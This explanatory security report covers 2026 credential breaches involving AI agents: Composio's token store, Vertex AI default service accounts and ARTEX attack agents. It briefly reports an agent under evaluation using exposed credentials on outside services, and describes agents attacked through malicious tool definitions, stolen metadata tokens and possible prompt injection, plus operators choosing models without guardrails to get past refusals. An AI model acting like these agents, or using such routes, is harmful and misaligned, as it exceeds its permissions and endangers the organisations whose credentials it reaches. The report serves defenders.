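Vercel changed the default in its command-line tool almost at once. According to release notes from about 20 April, copied in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*, the tool makes new variables for live and preview sites sensitive unless the developer opts out. The dashboard's default seems not to have changed as quickly. Trend Micro wrote on 21 April that developers using the dashboard still had to opt in, and the July lesson still includes a step for turning on the switch.

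In late August, Vercel replaced the switch with two variable types, described in *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. People with access can read a Config value after it is saved, but not a Secret. Variables that were already sensitive became Secrets automatically. The names are clearer than "non-sensitive", but a developer can still save a password as Config. The update also retired the rule that let a team's owner force every new variable to be sensitive, because that rule applied to harmless settings too. A new optional rule requires a live site's secrets to differ from those in test versions, so that a leaked test value doesn't open the live system.

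Two other changes reduce the number of secrets that can leak. Since July, Vercel has removed sensitive values of 32 characters or more from the logs it produces when building a site (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). In its 31 August newsletter, Vercel (2026) announced the general release of Vercel Connect, which gives apps and agents short-lived, scoped tokens so customers don't have to store long-lived keys for the services those apps and agents use.

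All these changes protect the secrets at the end of the chain, but Vercel's bulletin lists no change to the rules on which outside apps its employees may connect to Google Workspace.

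## The Composio breach of 2026 and the storage of tokens for agents

Composio stores tokens for agents that other companies build, whereas Drift and Context.ai stored them for their own products. If a developer wants an agent to read Gmail, file bugs in Jira and edit code on GitHub, Composio sets up the OAuth flow for each service, keeps the tokens safe and renews them before they expire, so the developer doesn't have to. It also gives the agent one interface for every service. In May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio's systems and obtained tokens for about 5,000 connections, nearly all of them to GitHub.

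### What the platform stores

Composio keeps a record, called a connected account, of each user's connection to a service. According to Composio's *Connected Accounts*, this record holds the user's OAuth tokens or API keys so that tools can act for that user. Suppose Ana's assistant comes from a small company that uses Composio. When she connects her calendar, Composio stores the token, and the company needs only a Composio API key. To look up Thursday's events, the assistant sends Composio the name of a tool and the date. Composio sends the calendar service a request with Ana's token and returns the answer to the assistant.

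The small company's API key therefore gives access to the accounts of all the users in its project, and Composio's own systems give access to every project.

According to an April changelog (Composio, 2026), all teams on Composio's default Gmail connection share one OAuth application, which Composio owns. The tokens belong to that application, whichever company's agent uses them. If Google suspended the application because someone had misused one team's token, every team would lose its default Gmail connection.

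There is a reasonable case for central storage, since a specialist may well protect each token better than a small developer would. Choubey (2026), in *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context*, argues on Composio's behalf that developers who manage tokens themselves often leave them in environment variables or pass them through the language model, where a log or a prompt injection can expose them. An incident at Vercel had just exposed customers' environment variables. But Composio connects to more than 1,000 services, and one break-in can expose accounts at any of them.

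This risk is older than AI agents. TechTarget's *Stolen OAuth tokens lead to 'dozens' of breached GitHub repos* reports that in 2022 someone stole tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two services for software developers, and used them to download private code from dozens of organizations. Auth0's *Connected Accounts for Token Vault* describes a product that, much like Composio, stores users' access and refresh tokens for outside services.

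### From a monitoring agent to the tool sandbox

Composio calls each service through a piece of code known as a connector. It used an internal agent to watch its infrastructure and report connectors that failed, and automated repair systems to fix them. In its security bulletin, Composio (2026) describes how the attacker moved through these systems:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits until one gave a foothold in the monitoring agent.
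2. From there, the attacker obtained elevated access to the repair systems.
3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs its tools. (A tool definition sets out an operation that an agent can call.)
4. By chaining these steps, the attacker was eventually able to run arbitrary code in the sandbox.

Composio hasn't published the permissions of each system, but most of them can be inferred from what each system does. Suppose a calendar service renames a field and the connector starts to fail. The monitoring agent detects the failure and alerts the repair system, which registers a corrected tool. The sandbox runs that tool the next time a customer's agent requests a calendar. If nobody reviews the correction, a report from the monitoring agent can lead to new code running in the sandbox. The attacker could use the same path,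 because the repair system had to be able to change tools and the sandbox had to run them.

Scalekit, a competitor of Composio, blames "implicit trust" for the move from the monitoring agent to the repair system, meaning that the repair system accepted the agent's requests because of where they came from. This explanation is plausible, though Composio doesn't use the phrase.

An internal agent of this kind can be more dangerous than any customer's agent because it repairs connectors that many customers share, while a customer's agent works with the accounts in one project. The internal agent may hold no customer tokens, but it can change the code that handles them. A review that listed only stored credentials would miss this risk, just as a review of Hardy's compiler would have found nothing wrong with the code that wrote debugging output.

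It is unclear whether the attacker tricked the monitoring agent with injected text or exploited an ordinary software flaw. An agent that reports failures presumably reads error messages, and outsiders can influence what those contain, so prompt injection was possible. Composio says only that a language model had generated the attack patterns. It also thinks the attacker probably used advanced AI, citing the attacker's speed and knowledge of Composio's systems. Vercel gave much the same evidence.

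Scalekit argues that the defence should have focused on stopping data from leaving the sandbox. If code in the sandbox can't send data to an address the attacker controls, the attacker gains little from the earlier steps. This would help, but it is harder for Composio than for most companies because its sandbox has to contact many outside services. Some of them, including GitHub, let anyone open an account and store data.

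### What the attacker obtained

Composio's table of leaked connections lists 5,001 for GitHub, 12 for Gmail and 29 across two dozen other connectors, for a total of 5,042. Composio says this is about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had roughly 1.7 million. It describes many of the leaked connections as internal test accounts, but the table marks only 19 that way. Composio has not explained why nearly all the leaked connections were for GitHub, or how the attacker got from running code in the sandbox to the tokens.

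The percentage is a poor measure of how much the attacker could reach. Kapoor (2026) points out in *The Composio Breach* that a GitHub token may let its holder read and change private repositories, depending on its scopes. One of the leaked tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. The company responded by obfuscating the code to make further weaknesses harder for the attacker to find, and took its dashboard offline while it did so. The attacker could still read any copy they had already made.

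The attacker also probably had access to a cache of 5,241 Composio API keys. Composio cancelled them all but has not confirmed that anyone took them. Kapoor, who works for a security vendor, treats them as stolen and adds them to the GitHub tokens to get "10,242 doors". That total counts each token and each key equally, although a GitHub token belongs to one user's connection and a Composio API key works for a whole project, which may have one connected account or thousands.

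An API key could also be used to obtain tokens. Before 22 April, Composio's interface returned full access and refresh tokens to customers who had turned off a masking setting. The April change ended this for connections through Composio's own OAuth applications. Customers who had registered their own application could still retrieve the tokens, so at the time of the breach anyone with such a customer's key could have copied them. Deleting the key afterwards would not have invalidated the copied tokens.

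There is no public evidence of what the attacker did with most of the tokens. Composio asked customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. While its investigation continued, the company declined to say whether the attacker had read users' mail or project data.

### Employees' mailboxes and emailed sign-in links

Composio does report one use of stolen tokens. The attacker obtained some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into "auxiliary systems" through emailed sign-in links, the same way Ana's mail token could open her file store. There was little evidence in the Drift breach that intruders had used the credentials they found, but Composio confirms that its attacker did.

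The attacker did this from Composio's staging system, a copy of the product used for testing. Composio doesn't explain how the tokens got there. Employees may have tested the Gmail connector with their work accounts, which would have put tokens for real mailboxes in a system that companies often protect less well than the live product. A test mailbox with no other accounts linked to it would have been much less useful to the attacker.

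Accounts of the breach differ on when the attacker used the sign-in links. Kapoor puts the Gmail token first and says the attacker used a sign-in link to enter the monitoring agent. Composio says the attacker got into that agent by trying exploits, and does not say when the sign-in links were used. If Kapoor is right, a second factor at sign-in might have stopped the whole attack. If the links came later, the attacker was using tokens from Composio's own systems to get further into the company. Composio's reference to the staging system fits the later date somewhat better, since the attacker would already have been inside it.

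Composio revoked the Gmail tokens and advised other companies to turn off emailed sign-in links for auxiliary systems. Without those links, someone who steals another mail token cannot use the mailbox to sign in to those systems.

### What revocation could and could not undo

Nine days before the breach, Composio had added a way for customers to revoke a connection's tokens at the service that issued them. In the announcement, *New Endpoint* (2026), the company warned that deleting a connected account only removed the tokens from Composio, and that they might keep working at Google or GitHub until they expired. Customers who wanted to revoke a token had to do it before deleting the connection.

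Revocation was only "best-effort", because some services let Composio cancel an access token but not the refresh token, and others let it cancel neither.

Users of Hyperagent, an agent product that relied on Composio, could need to remove access in two places. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explains that disconnecting an account on Hyperagent's settings page removed the credential from Hyperagent but did not revoke access at the service. Hyperagent told its users to look in their Google account for an app that mentioned Composio and remove it there.

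| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an account in Hyperagent | Hyperagent's use of the connection | The token at the service |
| Deleting a connected account in Composio | Calls through that connection | Copies of the token |
| Deleting a Composio API key | Requests made with that key | Tokens that someone copied with it earlier |
| Revoking an OAuth token at the service | Use of that token by anyone | The refresh token, if the service cancels only the access token |
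| Cancelling an API key at the service that issued it | Use of that key by anyone | Other keys for the same account |

Composio eventually revoked tokens across about 100 connectors, including many it had no evidence the attacker had touched. The connections it could not revoke made up less than 5%. If that share refers to all active connections, it could be as many as 84,000 connections, far more than the number known to have leaked.

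Google accounts for some of these. According to Composio, Google refuses to revoke a token through the usual interface if a Workspace administrator approved the app, even though the token still works. The administrator has to remove the app instead. Requiring administrator approval might have kept Context.ai out of Vercel's mail, but here that approval meant Composio couldn't cancel the token by itself. Google also refuses if somebody has deleted or disabled the OAuth application, so a company that responds to a breach by deleting its application first may make the tokens harder to cancel.

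API keys for outside services were a bigger problem. OAuth has a standard way to revoke tokens, but users usually create API keys by hand on a service's website, and often only they can cancel them. Composio found a way to revoke keys for a handful of services, including Vercel and Cloudflare. For the rest, it asked customers to contact their users. It also wrote to more than 50 providers, including OpenAI and Datadog, so that they could cancel exposed keys whose owners Composio could not reach.

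Composio and Hyperagent sometimes gave conflicting instructions. Composio says it had revoked Vercel keys by 9:30 a.m. on 24 May, but it didn't add this to its bulletin until 12:53 p.m. Hyperagent's page, updated at noon that day, gave Vercel as an example of a service whose keys neither company could revoke. Deleting the key, as Hyperagent advised, protected users whether or not Composio had already revoked it.

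Customers also had to act on changing information. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says that Composio's first message on 23 May indicated that Hatz AI was not affected. But late that day, Composio recommended that all users replace their API keys and reset every connected account. Hatz AI switched off the integrations and revoked what keys it could. Mintlify, another customer, ended its integrations with Composio and "attempted to revoke" its own customers' credentials.

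Revoking keys and tokens on this scale is disruptive. Composio deleted every API key created before the night of 22 May, and any product that still used one stopped working. It limited keys to the internet addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach, which locked out some legitimate users whose addresses had changed. People whose tokens it had cancelled had to approve their connections again. A company that isn't sure what an attacker took has to weigh this disruption against the chance that the tokens are still in use.

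GitHub has since made one part of this easier. Its emergency controls used to cancel all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators can now cancel only certain types, such as OAuth app tokens, and leave the keys developers use for daily work.

### The redesign and who has checked it

Composio says it has since rebuilt how it handles credentials. As of September, according to O'Leary (2026) in *Two questions every security review asks us*, it stores only hashes of its own API keys, from which nobody can recover the originals. A cache that held only hashes would have been far less useful to the attacker. The platform also no longer returns users' tokens to any customer, so someone who steals an API key can't use it to copy them, but can still use it to make calls. Simionescu (2026), in *Scoped API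 Keys & IP Whitelisting Guide*, explains how customers can limit those calls by giving a key read, write or no permission for each type of resource.

Each tool call now runs in its own container, which exists only for that call. Composio decrypts the token just before it is needed and keeps no copy in the container. This should prevent one compromised call from exposing the whole token store. It would not fully protect against a malicious tool definition. If an attacker altered a popular GitHub tool, every call to it could still expose that call's token.

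O'Leary also says internal services must prove their identity to one another and share no fixed passwords. That makes it harder to impersonate the monitoring agent, but it helps less if an attacker controls the real agent, since its requests would come with a genuine identity. O'Leary doesn't say what the monitoring agent and repair systems may now do, or whether a person approves changes to tools.

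Customers can now hold the encryption keys themselves. O'Leary writes that if they revoke the master key, every credential "goes dead immediately". Revoking the key makes the encrypted copies in Composio's store unusable, but it does not disable a token that an attacker has already copied in readable form.

Two of Composio's defaults still leave some of the old risk. When a connected account is deleted, Composio does not ask the service to revoke its token unless the developer adds an option to the request. Composio also keeps logs of the full contents of requests and responses for up to a year unless a customer turns this off. If an agent reads a file or email that contains a password, that password may end up in the logs, much as customers' keys ended up in Cloudflare's support tickets.

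O'Leary names three outside parties. An auditor has attested to Composio's controls under SOC 2 Type II, a standard for checking whether a company's security controls worked as described over a period of time. AppSecure, a testing firm, tried to break into the platform and confirmed that Composio had fixed every serious flaw it found. Latacora helps run Composio's security programme, so it is closer to in-house staff than to an independent reviewer.

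These are useful signs, but they come from Composio's own account, and the company provides the summary of AppSecure's test only on request. O'Leary says AppSecure tested the web application, the developer interfaces and the software kits. O'Leary does not mention the monitoring agent and repair systems, where the attack began.

In May, Hyperagent, a Composio customer with its own users to protect, verified for itself that the OAuth tokens Composio reported as revoked no longer worked.

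## Google Vertex AI and the default credentials an agent runs with

The tokens that intruders took from Drift, Context.ai and Composio existed because somebody had approved a connection. An agent on a cloud platform usually also has a credential that the platform supplies so that the agent can use the cloud's own services. If the developer doesn't choose this credential, the platform assigns a default one and sets its permissions.

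Researchers have repeatedly examined this default on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running AI models. Google has since renamed the platform the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its service for hosting agents, then called Agent Engine, is now Agent Runtime. The researchers ran demonstrations, and none reported a real intrusion.

### Where a hosted agent gets its token

Suppose Ana's employer wants an agent that answers staff questions about stock levels. Ben, a developer, writes it and uploads it to Agent Engine, which runs it on a machine Google manages. The agent has to read a stock file in the company's cloud storage. Ben could put a storage key in the agent's settings, but an intruder who could read those settings would get the key, as happened to Vercel's customers.

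Vertex AI attaches a service account to the machine that runs the agent. The agent's code gets a short-lived access token for that account from the *metadata service*, an internal address that programs on the machine can contact, so nobody has to store or renew a key. However, the metadata service gives the token to any code on the machine that sends a correctly formed request, including code that someone else has inserted into one of the agent's tools.

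Ana can send the agent questions, Ben can change its code, and the service account the agent runs as determines what data that code can read. Google Cloud customers group their resources into *projects*. Ben may not have permission to open the payroll files in the same project as the stock file, but if the service account can read them, he can write an agent that reads them for him.

Google had documented this by May 2025, before the 2026 studies. *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, Google Cloud's Chinese-language guide to access control in Vertex AI, explained that a running resource has its own identity, separate from its creator's. This identity might be able to read all the files in the project's storage and all the project's data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

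Google calls the service accounts that it creates and manages for this purpose *service agents*, although they have nothing to do with AI agents.

### What Unit 42 reached from one agent

For *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it in a controlled environment. They gave the agent a tool that requested the service account's token from the metadata service and included it in the reply. Anyone who called the agent then received the token.

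The token belonged to Agent Engine's default service account. The researchers could use it to list and read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. The storage permissions did not let them change or delete anything. In Ben's case, somebody with the token could read the payroll files as well as the stock file. If the project also held a database backup with passwords in it, that person could use them to get into whatever they opened.

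Each deployed agent runs in a separate project that Google manages, and the default service account's token also let the researchers read the storage there. They found the files used to deploy the agent, one of which named internal Google projects and a restricted bucket. With the same token, they downloaded private software packages that form the core of Agent Engine from Google's repositories, and saw the names of other packages they had not known about. When they tried to open those repositories with an ordinary customer account, they were denied access.

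Unit 42's researchers could not open the restricted bucket with this access. Google also told them that its controls prevent the service account from altering the packages used in production, which would stop an attacker from planting code in other customers' agents this way. Unit 42 doesn't describe testing those controls itself. The researchers also warned that the file format used for the agent's code can run hidden commands when a program opens it. They thought an attacker might use this to install a lasting backdoor, but did not test the idea.

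### Why the token could not open Gmail

Google Cloud checks a service account's request against both the token's OAuth scopes and the permissions administrators have granted to the account. The request succeeds only if both allow it.

Unit 42 found that the default scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers could not narrow them. But the service account had no permission to use those services by default, so the token did not give access to any mailboxes. The broad scopes would matter if an administrator later granted the account that permission for another purpose.

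### What access the demonstration assumed

The Unit 42 demonstration began with a malicious agent already running in the project, which is a large assumption. A real attacker would first have to get malicious code into an agent. They could use an account that is allowed to update agents, or persuade a developer to deploy the code. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could publish a ready-made agent that looks useful and wait for companies to install it.

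In separate research on Vertex AI, Unit 42 found that an attacker could replace a customer's model without having an account in the customer's project. Google's software used a predictable name for the bucket to which it uploaded the model. An attacker who knew the customer's project ID could create a bucket with that name first, receive the upload and quickly replace the model with a malicious one. The flaw affected certain versions of the software and concerned models, not agents.

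Prompt injection would be enough only if the agent already had a tool that could run code or make the necessary request to the metadata service. Neither Unit 42 nor XM Cyber, another security company that studied the platform, demonstrated such an attack. An agent that can only look up product numbers would be hard to use this way, but one that writes and runs its own programs might be much easier.

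Some accounts of the research blur the difference between a demonstration and an attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the problem "could allow" attackers to misuse agents. But OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a public incident monitor, says that the permissions "enabled unauthorized access to sensitive customer data". A reader could take this to mean that a customer had lost data, but Unit 42 reports no such victim, although the private packages it downloaded did belong to Google. Intruders have misused cloud service identities in other cases. These studies are evidence of what the defaults allowed, but they don't measure how often anyone exploited them.

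### How a low-privileged user could get a stronger account

Two months before the Unit 42 report, XM Cyber's *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described two ways that someone with limited access to a project could get a token for one of Google's default service accounts.

The first method requires permission to update an existing agent. The researchers updated an agent with an ordinary currency conversion tool that contained hidden code. When someone next used the tool, the code gave them control of the machine, which let them get the service account's token from the metadata service. The update could use a public bucket from any account, so they did not need access to the project's storage to upload the new code.

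The token let them read the project's storage, as in Unit 42's demonstration. It also let them read users' chat sessions with agents and the agents' *memories*, which are notes kept from earlier conversations. If Ana had told the stock agent about a confidential order, Ben could use the token to read that conversation even if his own account did not allow it. The permissions Shparaga and Hasson list also covered updating sessions and every operation on memories, so an attacker could probably have changed what an agent remembered, though the researchers describe only reading.

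The second method involves Ray, a library for spreading large computing jobs over a group of machines, called a cluster. Google lets customers run Ray clusters on Vertex AI. A user with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which is supposed to be read-only, could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a command line on its main machine. This gave the user full control of the machine and access to its service account's token, which they could use to read and write data in storage, logs and BigQuery.

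The service account had permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which would have added many more arrows to the credential graph. Google blocked the operation because the token's scopes did not cover it. Unit 42 had found the reverse, where the scopes covered Gmail but the account had no permission to use it.

Shparaga and Hasson call both methods confused deputy attacks. The term partly fits, because the platform runs a user's code with authority that the user doesn't have. But unlike Hardy's user, the attacker on Vertex AI obtains the token itself and can use it for anything it permits until it expires.

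### The same accounts in 2024 and 2026

Researchers had used one of these service accounts in an earlier study of Vertex AI, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (The Hacker News, 2024). They needed only permission to create a custom training job, which runs a customer's own code while training a model. The job ran with the Custom Code service account, which XM Cyber later reached through Ray. In 2024 this account could create, read, change and delete storage buckets throughout the project and access every BigQuery table.

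| Study and route | Access needed at the start | Service account obtained | What the token could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, 2024, training job | Permission to create a job | Custom Code | All storage and BigQuery data in the project |
| Shparaga and Hasson, 2026, Ray | Permission to view a cluster | Custom Code | Storage, logs and BigQuery data, with permission to write |
| Shparaga and Hasson, 2026, Agent Engine | Permission to update an agent | Reasoning Engine | Chat sessions, memories and read access to storage |
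| Unit 42, 2026, Agent Engine | Malicious code in a deployed agent | Reasoning Engine | Read access to all storage in the project, and some of Google's private software |

In the 2024 study's second attack, a company deploys a poisoned model from a public repository. The model ran under a different service account with read-only access, which was enough to copy every other deployed model in the project. The researchers also obtained the custom layers customers had trained for their language models, even though Google's console does not let customers export those models.

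Google fixed what Unit 42 called "these specific issues". XM Cyber's findings suggest that the fix left the Custom Code account with broad permissions, because a user could still reach it another way and write to much the same data. Unit 42 also described access to Google's private software in both of its studies, through different service accounts. Closing one route to a powerful account protects it only until somebody finds another, and each new feature that runs customers' code may add a route.

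### Google's replies and the new agent identity

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. This answer has some merit for Agent Engine, because a developer who can update an agent can already change everything it does, and Google had warned in its documentation that the running code had its own permissions. An administrator who lets Ben update the stock agent may still be surprised that this lets him read the payroll files. The answer is much less convincing for Ray, since a role called Viewer should not give anyone full control of a machine.

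After the Unit 42 report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed how its development kit deploys agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. It mainly advised customers to replace the default with a dedicated service account that has only the permissions the agent needs. In storage, the stock agent's account would then be able to read only the bucket with the stock file.

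A dedicated account also lets an administrator decide whether Ben should have the account's access at all. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a developer must have permission to use the account before deploying an agent with it. It is less clear whether Google repeats this check when somebody updates a running agent, as XM Cyber did.

According to the same instructions, a dedicated account will probably need the Agent Platform User role, which is also the recommended role for people who work with Agent Runtime. If this role allows its holder to deploy agents, an attacker who stole the dedicated account's token might be able to launch a new agent with the default account and regain the broad storage access. Neither research team reports testing this. A customer could avoid the risk by giving the dedicated account a narrower role.

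Google now recommends *agent identity*, a newer option that gives each agent its own identity instead of a service account that several agents can share. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it only for test environments. By April 2026, Google Cloud recommended it generally, though it was still in preview, and by June Google had removed the preview label.

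An agent with its own identity starts with little more than permission to write logs, call models and use its own sessions and memories. It cannot read the company's files until somebody grants it access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that the agent's tokens are also sender-constrained, meaning they work only from the environment where the agent runs, so Google rejects a token that an attacker copies to another computer. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both identities.

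Malicious code inside the agent could still use the token there and send the results out, so the narrow starting permissions are the more important protection against the attacks that Unit 42 and XM Cyber demonstrated.

### What customers still have to do

According to Google Cloud, agents still ran with the shared default service account in August 2026 unless the developer chose otherwise. Customers therefore have to select agent identity or a dedicated account when deploying an agent, and check which account existing agents use. XM Cyber also advises them to restrict who can update agents and to review everyone with the Viewer role, since Google had not promised to change how Ray works.

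Customers can undo much of the benefit of agent identity by granting permissions too widely. Google lets an administrator grant a role to every agent in a project or organization with one command. Google Cloud suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, but recommends granting access to data agent by agent. If an administrator gives every agent access to all storage, a compromised stock agent can read the payroll files again. An administrator can reduce this risk with a separate policy that limits which resources an agent may reach, even if someone later grants it broader permissions.

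When a job needs sensitive data, a company can split the work between agents. Google gives the example of a warranty service in which only one agent can query the BigQuery tables. A second agent sends it a serial number and gets back a simple status such as "Covered". An attacker who took over the second agent could still look up warranties one serial number at a time, but could not use that agent's permissions to copy the tables.

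## The ARTEX intrusions and agents that use leaked credentials

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft described a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to search for secrets left in public code. In the earlier cases, the agents belonged to the victims or their suppliers. These attackers needed only a leaked secret, whereas an attacker on Vertex AI had to get code running inside a customer's project before stealing a default credential.

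Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that the attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which are passwords for applications rather than people. ARTEX is a penetration testing tool, meant for finding a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the campaign was under way by August. The attackers used the secrets that still worked to enter companies' systems on Microsoft 365 and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where they took storage keys, keys for AI services and the contents of key stores.

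### Five minutes from search to key store

One intrusion in the campaign got most of the attention because of its speed. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes the chain:

1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's secret.
2. It used the secret to sign in as that application to Microsoft Entra ID, the service that controls access to a company's Microsoft systems.
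3. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and cryptographic keys.

One batch of requests to the vault failed because the agent used the wrong version of the vault's API. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the correct version.

Security engineers tell developers to store passwords in a vault instead of in their code. But a program needs a credential to open the vault, and in this case that credential was in public code. In the credential graph, the leaked credential had an arrow to every password and key that the application could read in the vault.

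### Why an application secret involves no user

An application often uses a secret to prove its identity to the authorization server. Someone who stole only this secret from Ana's assistant could not open her calendar, because they would also need an authorization code, which the server issues only after she approves.

Under Hardt's client credentials grant, an application's secret is enough to get a token. Suppose Ben registers his employer's nightly backup job as an application in Entra ID, and an administrator grants its permissions. In IBM's setup instructions for one of its products, the administrator only has to add the permissions and click a button to consent for the whole directory. From then on, the job presents its secret each night and receives a token. 1E's *Accessing the Azure Key Vault using REST and oAuth* describes a similar arrangement for a key vault, in which a registered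 application uses a shared secret or a certificate.

If Ben publishes the job's code with the secret in it, anyone who finds the secret can make the same request as the job. There is no second factor to get past, and no consent screen appears because the administrator has already consented. The sign-in is valid, so alarms for failed logins do not go off, and it may look like the backup job's normal activity.

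The thief then has whatever access the administrator gave the job. That may be only read access to the folder the job backs up, or it may be access to the whole vault if the administrator wanted to avoid having to add permissions later.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them. With managed identities, as with the service accounts on Vertex AI, the developer has no secret to put in the code.

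Agents had used stolen application identities before the November report. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an agent-driven attack in which the intruder surveyed Azure systems, deleted resources and looked for further credentials.

### What the agent changed

ARTEX's operator sets a goal in ordinary language. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a planner agent reads a record of the system's findings so far and issues a short task. A worker agent carries it out with standard tools and adds the results to the record. The planner uses the updated record to choose the next task, and the cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or a preset limit.

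Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes the record as two graphs, one of the target's systems and one of the steps tried and weaknesses found. ARTEX builds something like a credential graph as it works, and tests the arrows by attempting the access they represent. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX has automatically mapped what stolen Azure credentials permit, using checks that take less than a second.

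An ordinary script that requests the wrong version of an interface fails until somebody edits it, unless its author anticipated the problem. The 28-second recovery therefore suggests that an agent corrected the request. According to Infobae, Microsoft presents such sequences as indications of how the agents behaved. They are not conclusive, because a script that tried several versions in turn could leave much the same log.

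The security firm CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and that a human operator steered the agents at key decision points. It confirmed that the group went on to act inside nine of those organizations.

The methods are mostly old. Microsoft says that attackers have long searched public code for secrets, and that ARTEX has made the search and the follow-on attacks faster and larger. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up work they were already doing. Google's researchers call the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

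The attackers had a practical reason to take keys for AI services, because agents need a language model and somebody has to pay for it. Black Engineer relays a report from Amazon's cloud division, which set up decoys that imitated language model services. Between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents sent these decoys requests that contained records of the attackers' campaigns. In the largest ARTEX campaign that Amazon saw, agents stole credentials for AI models and used them to look for more credentials.

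### How much the speed matters

The five-minute figure comes from a single case. It counts from the start of the agent's search, not from the day the secret leaked, so the secret could have been public for a year before the agent looked.

Many leaked secrets remain usable for that long. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. An attacker searching by hand would have had years to find those, so a faster attacker makes little difference to the companies that own them.

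Speed matters more to a company that notices a leak and cancels the secret the same afternoon. That company might have been quick enough against a person but too slow against an agent that was already searching. Help Net Security's article, which presents GitGuardian's view, argues that the time between a leak and its first abuse is what has changed. That may well be true, but the five-minute figure doesn't measure that time.

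The FBI warned in an alert of 13 November that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This is probably not independent evidence, since the FBI cites another source for the figure and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* attributes the same figure to Microsoft. Google's researchers describe a case in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In September, Google reported that several agents had carried out a credential-harvesting operation in under six hours. These times cover different parts of an attack, so comparing them cannot show whether attacks are getting faster.

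An attacker who can search quickly can also search more code for leaked credentials. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Some of these may never have given access to anything important.

### GitGuardian's test

GitGuardian also tested how well an ARTEX agent finds secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository. Some were in configuration files, and others were in old versions of the code or on side branches, which are parallel copies that developers use for unfinished work. The version of ARTEX they used had no specialized tool for finding secrets. In some prompts, the researchers told the agent to look for exposed secrets, and in others they asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

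In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began searching for credentials within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention them.

One of the planted secrets was an Amazon key that appeared in only one saved version of the code. The agent still recovered it, because Git, the system GitHub is built on, keeps every saved version. A developer who deletes a leaked key from the code removes it only from the current version.

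The agent did all this with commands that developers use every day. GitGuardian has catalogued roughly 45 attack frameworks of this kind, counting variants. Only four come with a secret scanner connected to the agent, but the test suggests that the others can find secrets without one.

The result is plausible, but GitGuardian has a commercial interest in it, and its account in Help Net Security gives neither the number of runs nor the name of the model. The eight-out-of-nine figure covers only "every run where the agent investigated", so it is not a success rate for all attempts. The agent's decision to look for secrets, which the article emphasizes, is less surprising when the prompt asks for a security assessment, since a human reviewer would look for them too. An agent searching all of GitHub has to choose among millions of repositories, most of which contain nothing useful, whereas this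 agent had one repository with nine secrets.

The test also stopped at discovery, because the model declined to use the credentials it had found. An attacker can choose a different model, since ARTEX has none of its own and connects to whichever one its operator selects. The FBI reports that the DeepSeek Flash family was the most common choice on the attackers' installations that researchers have examined, partly because those models showed no observable guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. Operators can also use models modified to remove their refusals.

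Even without a malicious operator, an agent can use credentials it finds. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent under evaluation had used exposed credentials on four outside services.

### Application credentials at ConnectWise

A secret in public code usually gives access to one organization's systems, but credentials for a supplier's application can give access to those of all its customers, as Drift's tokens did. In October 2026 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and considers aligned with the Chinese state, used stolen credentials for applications belonging to ConnectWise, whose products include a backup service for Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), ARTEX accelerated the attack. How the group obtained the credentials is uncertain.

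The same group also used ARTEX to guess passwords. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 151,000 login attempts against 327 accounts at eight organizations all failed. As a rough comparison, the attackers signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes when they had four application credentials.

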